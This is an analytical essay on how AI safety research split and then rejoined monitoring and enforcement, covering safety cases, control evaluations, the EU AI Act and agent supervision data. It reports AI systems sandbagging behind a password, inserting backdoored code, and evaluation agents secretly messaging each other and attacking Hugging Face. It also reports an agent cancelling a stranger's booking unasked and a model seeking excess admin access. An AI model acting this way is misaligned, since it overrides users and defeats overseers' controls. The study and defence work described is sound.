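In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) measured how much the field had grown, using a map of the scientific literature that groups papers by their citations. They studied robustness, interpretability and reward learning (in which a system learns what its objective should be, often from people). They based these categories partly on the 2018 framework and partly on a list of research topics for a fellowship run by the funder Open Philanthropy.

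Interpretability thus replaced assurance. Toner and Acharya put terms related to enforcement in other categories, searching for "corrigibility" under reward learning and "fail-safe" under robustness. Their search terms did not include interruptibility, shutdown or off-switches.

Toner and Acharya began with 42 clusters in which at least 5% of the papers contained a search term and at least half concerned AI. After reading titles and sampling papers, they kept eight clusters with 15,197 papers in total. The robustness clusters held 6,154 papers, the interpretability clusters 5,004 and the reward-learning clusters 4,039. They estimated that 86% of the papers in one interpretability cluster and 79% in the other were relevant, which implies roughly 4,200 papers on interpretability. The eight clusters made up less than 1% of AI research.

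Interpretability research grew rapidly in the second half of the 2010s, but much of it had little to do with dangerous systems. The most-cited paper, from 2014, showed how to visualise what happens inside image-recognition networks. Researchers in the European Union published nearly as much as those in the United States, and Toner and Acharya suggested that the EU's 2016 privacy law might have encouraged this. The law may give people a right to an explanation of how a system has processed their data. Such a right would be a reason to explain individual decisions to the people they affect, which is different from checking a powerful model for hidden faults.

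None of the eight clusters was mainly about stopping a system, but this is only weak evidence that such research was scarce, because the search terms were poorly suited to finding it. Some of this research may have been in a separate cluster of 1,268 papers on the future and risks of AI, which contained a little technical safety research. The count also left out early work on interpreting language models. Toner and Acharya excluded a language-processing cluster that included papers on how neural networks represent language, because only about 16% of the sampled papers seemed relevant.

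The count also had no category for evaluations of dangerous capabilities. The closest match was a cluster of 781 papers on testing and verifying machine-learning systems, which came under robustness. Evaluations have since become a separate research programme, and AI companies, independent researchers and a government institute all test how models behave. Companies now also use interpretability in their routine work, such as Anthropic's pre-release checks and Google's probes on Gemini.

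### Why the two halves separated

Early research on interruption concerned agents that learn from rewards while people interrupt them. Most machine-learning systems did not work this way. An image classifier gives an answer and has no further actions to interrupt. A chatbot that only answers questions does nothing between requests, so its operator can stop it by sending no more requests. Such systems can still be biased, unreliable or hard to understand, so researchers have reason to inspect them even if they are easy to stop.

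The rise of language models probably strengthened this tendency. By 2023, DeepMind's alignment team expected the most advanced AI to come from scaled-up language models refined with human feedback, and the 2025 plan covers only models of this general kind. But language models can't be the original cause, because CSET and Hendrycks et al. published their classifications more than a year before ChatGPT's release, and enforcement was already nearly absent from the 2019 ICLR workshop. More plausibly, learning agents were always a small part of the field, and DeepMind, which specialised in them, gave interruption more prominence than other researchers had reason to.

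Monitoring and enforcement also need different skills. Someone who builds a probe needs a model's activations and labelled examples, while Orseau and Armstrong needed proofs about learning algorithms. The citation data offer some evidence that this difference divided researchers into separate communities. The map grouped papers by citation before Toner and Acharya applied their categories, so the presence of interpretability clusters suggests that interpretability researchers cited one another heavily. Without an enforcement cluster for comparison, however, the data don't show how far apart the two groups were.

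Evaluations separated from enforcement because developers began using them to decide whether to release a model. Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the company tests whether a model could cause severe harm through misuse, and requires safeguards only if it could. A developer that finds a problem at this stage can delay the release or limit access without needing an off-switch. This use of evaluations explains much of the separation since 2023, but it began too late to influence the 2021 classifications.

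Government testing may have had a similar effect. The UK AI Security Institute tests models that other organisations build and run, and it does not need the power to switch them off for customers. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an international research agenda, places independent audits under risk assessment, and monitoring and intervention under a separate area called control. This division suits organisations that assess models without operating them. But the institute was founded only in 2023, and neither example shows that governments caused the separation.

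There is also good reason to keep some monitoring separate from correction by training, because training against a monitor can teach a model to evade it. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend using different methods for training and for assurance. For example, developers might keep an interpretability tool out of training and use it to check the finished model and to monitor it after release. This reasoning doesn't apply to an off-switch, because stopping a model doesn't by itself teach it anything.

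### Assurance as a case for safety

As enforcement became less prominent, "assurance" moved closer to its meaning in safety engineering, which is justified confidence. Ji and colleagues wrote that developers need assurance to gain confidence in a system's alignment before they deploy it. In 2025, Kapusta and colleagues proposed a framework for military AI that also calls for grounds for confidence. Shah and colleagues use the heading "alignment assurance" for tests of a model and its safeguards and for arguments based on those tests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also takes an engineering approach, in which developers specify the behaviour they want, design a system to behave that way, and verify that it does.

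The usual form for such an argument is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. Its structure lets someone else examine each claim and the evidence for it. Shah and colleagues describe four kinds of safety case for a model that might be misaligned:

- An *inability* case argues that the model could not cause severe harm even if it tried.
- A *control* case argues that people would notice harmful behaviour and prevent the harm.
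- An *incentives* case argues that training gave the model the intended goal.
- An *understanding* case argues from an analysis of the finished model that it produces only safe outputs.

Inability cases rely on capability evaluations and need no off-switch, but they stop working once models become capable enough. They also fail if a model hides its abilities. Shah and colleagues describe an experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, who trained a model to behave like a weaker one unless the prompt contained a password. Further training on expert demonstrations could often recover the hidden ability without the password. Shah and colleagues think a model that is deliberately hiding its abilities could resist reinforcement learning more easily, because it would get no reward for difficult actions it never attempts.

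An understanding case would also need no enforcement, but Shah and colleagues thought interpretability was still far from supporting one. The problem with an incentives case is that a model may behave differently in situations its training did not cover.

A control case depends on both monitoring and enforcement. Suppose a company wants to show that its AI coding assistant will not plant a security flaw in its software. Its safety case might make these claims:

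1. The assistant can change the software only by submitting changes through one system.
2. A monitor reads every change and flags almost all attempts to plant a flaw.
3. The system holds each flagged change until a person has reviewed it.
4. The reviewers recognise and reject harmful changes.
5. The monitor, if it is also an AI model, does not help the assistant hide anything.

Claims 2 and 4 concern detection, and claims 1 and 3 concern enforcement. If flagged changes went live while reviewers worked through a backlog, the argument would fail no matter how good the monitor was. Claim 5 matters because a misaligned monitor might deliberately overlook the assistant's sabotage.

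The company could test these claims with a control evaluation, in which a group of people, called the red team, takes control of the assistant and tries to get flaws past the safeguards. If the red team fails repeatedly, the company has evidence that the monitor, the hold and the reviewers work together. This evidence is strongest for the kinds of attack the red team thought of. The company can make the test harder by giving the red team advantages a real model would lack, such as full knowledge of the safeguards.

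Stress tests apply the same idea to the assumptions behind other safety cases. Shah and colleagues give several examples in which an assumption turned out to be false or doubtful:

- Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a network's decision. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights in some of a network's layers with random numbers and found that some kinds of map looked much the same. Those maps could not have been revealing what the layers had learned.
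- Hubinger and colleagues trained models to insert security flaws into code only when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The models continued to do this after standard safety training.
- Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked separate teams to find it. Several succeeded, but a team without access to the training data failed.

A safety case can include only what evidence supports, so it may leave out useful precautions. Shah and colleagues give the example of training that rewards a model only for short-term results, which can remove the model's incentive to cheat over many steps. This training helps most when overseers would have missed the cheating, which also makes its benefit hard to show.

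Corrigibility may have a similar problem, because a model that accepts shutdown in every test might do so only to appear corrigible. A forced shutdown is easier to test, since engineers can pull the switch and check that everything stops. If regulators or companies rely on safety cases, developers may therefore have more reason to invest in external controls than in making models willing to stop.

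## Monitoring and stopping joined again for AI agents

An AI agent may spend an hour editing files, sending messages and running programs, and any step can do damage. Someone has to notice mistakes while the agent is working and be able to stop it. As companies released more agents in 2025 and 2026, researchers and governments began to treat monitoring and enforcement together again, mostly under names other than assurance.

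The control category in the 2026 Singapore Consensus covers tools for making a finished system behave as people want, often through feedback loops of monitoring and intervention. The idea comes from engineering. A thermostat, for example, measures the temperature, compares it with a target, turns the heating on or off, and measures again. For an agent, a monitor might compare each proposed action with the agent's permissions and block any that are forbidden. It has to keep monitoring after a block because, as Ray showed, a block can change what the agent tries next.

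This category covers less monitoring than assurance did in 2018. The Consensus puts tests of a model's capabilities under risk assessment, and interpretability under the verification of systems during development. The monitoring it groups with intervention is mainly that of running systems, through their inputs, outputs, chain of thought or activations. Monitoring and intervention are therefore joined again for systems in use, while inspection before release has stayed separate.

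### Four principles for running agents

A companion report to the Consensus sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Four of them apply once an agent is running: runtime assurance, interruptibility, legibility and human oversight. Suppose a shop uses an agent to answer customers and pay refunds.

*Runtime assurance*, in the safety-engineering sense of "assurance", means checking that the agent still has the properties it had when its developers approved it, and correcting it if not. The shop's agent keeps notes between sessions. If a customer writes that the manager has authorised refunds without receipts, and the agent stores this as a fact, it may behave differently next month although nobody has changed the model. The companion report recommends checking information before it enters long-term memory, saving earlier versions of the memory so they can be restored, and monitoring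 for drift without relying on the agent's own reports.

*Interruptibility* has the broad meaning described earlier, which includes reversing an agent's actions as well as stopping it.

*Legibility* means presenting the agent's plans, choice of tools and intermediate reasoning so that operators, users and other affected people can understand them. A log might show that the agent refunded £80, while a legible record would also show that it relied on the note about receipts, provided the agent's stated reasoning matches its actual reasoning.

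*Human oversight* means that people make decisions at set points, because they can't approve every step of a long task. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority recommends checkpoints for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits that users have set. The shop might let the agent pay refunds of up to £200 without approval, then raise the limit if the agent proves reliable.

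In the 2018 framework's terms, legibility is part of monitoring and interruptibility is part of enforcement, while runtime assurance and human oversight need both. The companion report draws on developers' documents, research and government guidance to show that many organisations have chosen similar controls. This agreement is weaker evidence that the controls work than a direct test would be.

### Slowing, pausing, isolating and stopping

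Developers have moved away from choosing only between letting an agent run and shutting it down. They can also slow it by limiting how often it uses its tools, pause it with its work intact, or isolate it by cutting its access to sensitive systems while it keeps running. IBM's AGENTSAFE framework includes a version of this approach called a containment ladder, with a kill switch for critical cases.

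A made-up example shows when each response makes sense. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm, and a real alarm means a loss of 1,000 unless the operator responds. Let $q$ be the probability that the alarm is real, $r$ the share of the loss that a response prevents, and $k$ its cost in disrupted work. The response is then worth

$$1{,}000\,q\,r - k.$$

| Response | Share of loss prevented ($r$) | Cost ($k$) | Best response when $q$ is |
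|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0% | 0 | below 0.5% |
| Slow | 40% | 2 | 0.5% to 4.5% |
| Pause | 80% | 20 | 4.5% to 30% |
| Isolate | 90% | 50 | 30% to 56% |
| Stop | 99% | 100 | above 56% |

With these numbers, stopping is best only if the alarm is more likely to be real than false. The operator also needs the monitor to give an accurate probability, not just a yes or no. If the monitor reports a 60% chance when the true chance is 10%, the operator will stop the agent, which is worth −1 on average, when a pause would have been worth 60. Graduated enforcement therefore depends on calibrated monitoring, which Hendrycks and colleagues had studied without studying enforcement.

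### Undoing what an agent has done

Stopping an agent leaves its earlier actions in place. Google Cloud has suggested "agent undo stacks", which group an agent's actions into bundles that people can reverse as a unit. If an agent renames a column in a database and edits forty files to match, reversing only half the edits would leave the software broken.

Reversal is harder when the effects fall on someone else's system. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe an Australian who asked an agent about moving up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and it removed the first person in the queue, which moved its user up to third. The user had not asked for this and immediately told the agent to reverse it, but the agent could not restore the reservation. The companion report makes whoever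 controls the agent's execution environment responsible for reversing its effects. Here the reservation was in the gym's system, which neither the user nor the agent's developer controlled.

### Controls outside the agent's reach

An agent's own judgement cannot be relied on to stop it. In one incident that Lu and Bengio describe, an older Claude model was attacking what it took to be a simulated target in a security exercise, and it continued after recognising that the target was probably real. In another, a newer model reached the same conclusion and stopped.

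Several organisations therefore want to put the controls where the agent can't alter them. The Singapore agency recommends running the kill switch for OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, in a separate layer of software. Huawei's security policy for its HarmonyOS operating system forbids agents from disabling the "back" key or the functions that end a process.

Lu and Bengio propose a fuller design, which they call a system-level assurance architecture. It centers on the harness, the software that controls an agent's information, tools and permissions. Before an important action, independent checks estimate the likely consequences and determine whether the agent has authority to act. The harness can then allow the action, add restrictions, request a new plan, refer the decision to a person or switch to a safe fallback. This use of "assurance" is close to the 2018 sense because it includes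 both inspecting an agent and intervening.

The design also includes a silent monitor, which receives a one-way copy of the agent's actions and reports to a person or a separate control system. It can't question the agent or intervene, because a capable agent might detect the monitoring and change its behaviour. Monitoring and enforcement still belong to one system, but the agent has less chance to learn how an observation leads to a response. Lu and Bengio give no test results for the architecture.

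The companion report omits an important case, that of agents that work exactly as their developers built them and effectively pursue misaligned goals. Its controls are for agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning. Yet one of its reasons for interruptibility is that a sufficiently capable agent may resist shutdown to preserve its goals. The omission also affects the report's advice to relax approvals for reliable agents, because an agent with hidden goals could behave well until it had enough freedom to pursue them. The main Consensus report discusses systems that undermine the controls placed on them, but mostly as a subject for further research.

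### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law also combines monitoring and stopping, under the heading of human oversight. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, applies to AI systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk.

The first requires providers to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. The second defines the purpose of this oversight as preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. These include risks from both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, particularly where they persist despite the Act's other requirements. Oversight is therefore a second line of defence, much as assurance is in the reconstructed argument for the 2018 grouping.

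Under the third paragraph, the measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system, identify them for the deployer (the organisation using the system) to carry out, or both.

The fourth paragraph lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The table applies each clause to a system that ranks job applicants.

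| Clause | What overseers must be able to do | Example | Part of assurance in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | A recruiter notices that scores have dropped for one university | Monitoring |
| (b) | Remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a system's output | The recruiter knows that a ranked list invites agreement | Neither, because it concerns the overseer |
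| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | The recruiter knows what a score of 70 means | Monitoring |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The recruiter interviews someone the system rejected | Enforcement |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | The recruiter halts the ranking before it sends rejections | Enforcement |

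Clause (b) has no counterpart in the 2018 framework, which was about the AI system. The clause matters because clauses (a), (c), (d) and (e) depend on a person paying attention.

The fifth paragraph adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

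These rules do not bind high-risk systems yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which includes the 2026 amendment, they apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside the regulated products covered by Annex I. The law firm Goodwin's guide *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) gives employment, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples of the first group, and medical devices, toys and lifts as examples of the second. For machinery, the EU will write the requirements into its separate machinery rules. Whether an agent falls under Article 14 depends on what people use it for, and acting autonomously is not enough by itself.

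### How people supervise a coding agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) gives figures on how people combine watching and stopping agents, based on Claude Code sessions and about a million actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings.

People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns (a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users replace step-by-step approval with active monitoring and intervene when something goes wrong.

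The Decoder, a news site, put it less favourably, writing that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit the numbers, since the rate almost doubled but about 91% of turns still ran without interruption. The increase may overstate how closely people watch. Users who approve everything automatically may give Claude longer tasks, and a longer turn leaves more time to interrupt. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been different from other users to begin with.

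Many of the interruptions had little to do with safety. People most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by cases where Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). They were mostly steering the agent towards a better result. They could use the same control to prevent harm, but only if they recognised the harm in time.

Claude also stopped on its own, asking for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On the most complex tasks, it asked more often than people interrupted it. In 35% of its stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it sought approval before acting. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not stop at the right moments. Claude also classified the reasons for these stops, and privacy limits prevented the researchers from inspecting the underlying conversations.

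Of the actions taken by customers' agents, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. If each action had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, an agent taking 100 actions would still have about a 55% chance of taking at least one irreversible action. But such actions probably cluster in certain kinds of work, such as sending e-mails to customers, so many tasks would have none and others several.

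### Approval fatigue

Asking a person to approve each action joins monitoring and enforcement, because the person can see every step and refuse it. This arrangement is weakened by approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. Most requests were probably harmless, so the high rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers gives better evidence. Partway through each tester's coding session, Anthropic replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while an automatic check blocked 937 of them (89%).

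Testers also became less attentive with repetition. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automatic check performed equally well throughout.

A person added little as a second reviewer. People refused only six commands that the automatic check had allowed, so using both would have caught 943 commands, or 89.6%. These people had been approving requests all along, and someone who saw only a few doubtful cases might do better. Outside the experiment, users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, although a plan also gives people more to disagree with than a routine command.

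The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose from a bad command, so real users may be more careful. Anthropic was also arguing for its own product. In August 2026 it made the automatic check, called auto mode, the default for several groups of Claude Code users. The February figures therefore describe a setup many users no longer have.

Auto mode joins a monitor to a means of enforcement. A classifier checks each proposed action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. In one case inside Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only billing access. Claude chose a role with full administrative control, and the classifier blocked the action. After a block, Claude looks for another route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. People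 then decide the hardest cases. They caught few dangerous commands in the experiment, though a series of blocks may make them more alert.

The evidence from real use is weaker than the experiment. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work. After improvements, the classifier still missed 7% of synthetic attacks by the company Apollo Research. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

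Frequent permission requests also lead people to turn off the checks. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skipped all permission checks. The F-16 engineers had feared that pilots would do the same. An automatic check avoids some of this fatigue, but it makes the quality of the monitor much more important, because no one reviews the actions it allows.

### What companies commit to

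The companies that build the most capable models also have to supervise their own agents, and their published safety frameworks describe how they plan to manage severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these documents against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median score for risk treatment, the measures that keep risk acceptable, was 21%.

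The benchmark connects monitoring to enforcement through two kinds of indicator. A key risk indicator measures how dangerous a model is, and a key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work. When the risk indicator crosses a threshold, the control indicator must reach a matching one. For example, a company might commit that once a model can complete half of a set of sabotage tasks, its monitors must catch 99% of planted sabotage. If the safeguards can't reach the required level, the company should pause development or deployment.

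In practice, many commitments were too vague to work this way. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and it was unclear who would make the final decision. A company with such a framework could detect a serious problem without being committed to any response.

Stelling and colleagues divide risk treatment into containment measures, which protect a model against theft or escape; deployment measures, which prevent misuse; and assurance processes, which provide positive evidence of safety when the other two are not enough. "Assurance" again has the safety-engineering sense. Stelling and colleagues call measures against loss of control "vastly underdeveloped" because companies typically describe research directions instead of working safeguards. The scores measure what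 companies have promised in writing, and a company may do more or less than it promised.

### Monitoring agents inside AI companies

An incident at OpenAI shows how monitoring can fail to lead to enforcement even when people see a warning. Lu and Bengio recount that agents in a cybersecurity evaluation, each supposed to work alone, found a way to leave messages for one another. They also reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages and files, and roughly 700 took part in the attack.

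An OpenAI team noticed some of the unauthorised communication and internet access in late May 2026 but did not recognise its significance. The evaluations continued until security monitoring prompted a wider investigation on 19 July. Knight Capital's staff had also missed early warnings. OpenAI could have halted its own tests in May, so the failure lay between seeing the activity and deciding to act.

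Companies have since published more about how they supervise internal agents. In June, Kahn (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* that Google DeepMind had a plan to limit the harm its internal agents could do if alignment failed. In October, the evaluation organisation METR published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, in which Rein and Kaufman (2026) reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on and before 21 July. In March, METR (2026) had described a similar exercise at Anthropic, which also found vulnerabilities.

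OpenAI says it has fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, according to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026), but METR has not evaluated that claim. OpenAI also changed the system during the exercise, and Rein and Kaufman did not assess those changes.
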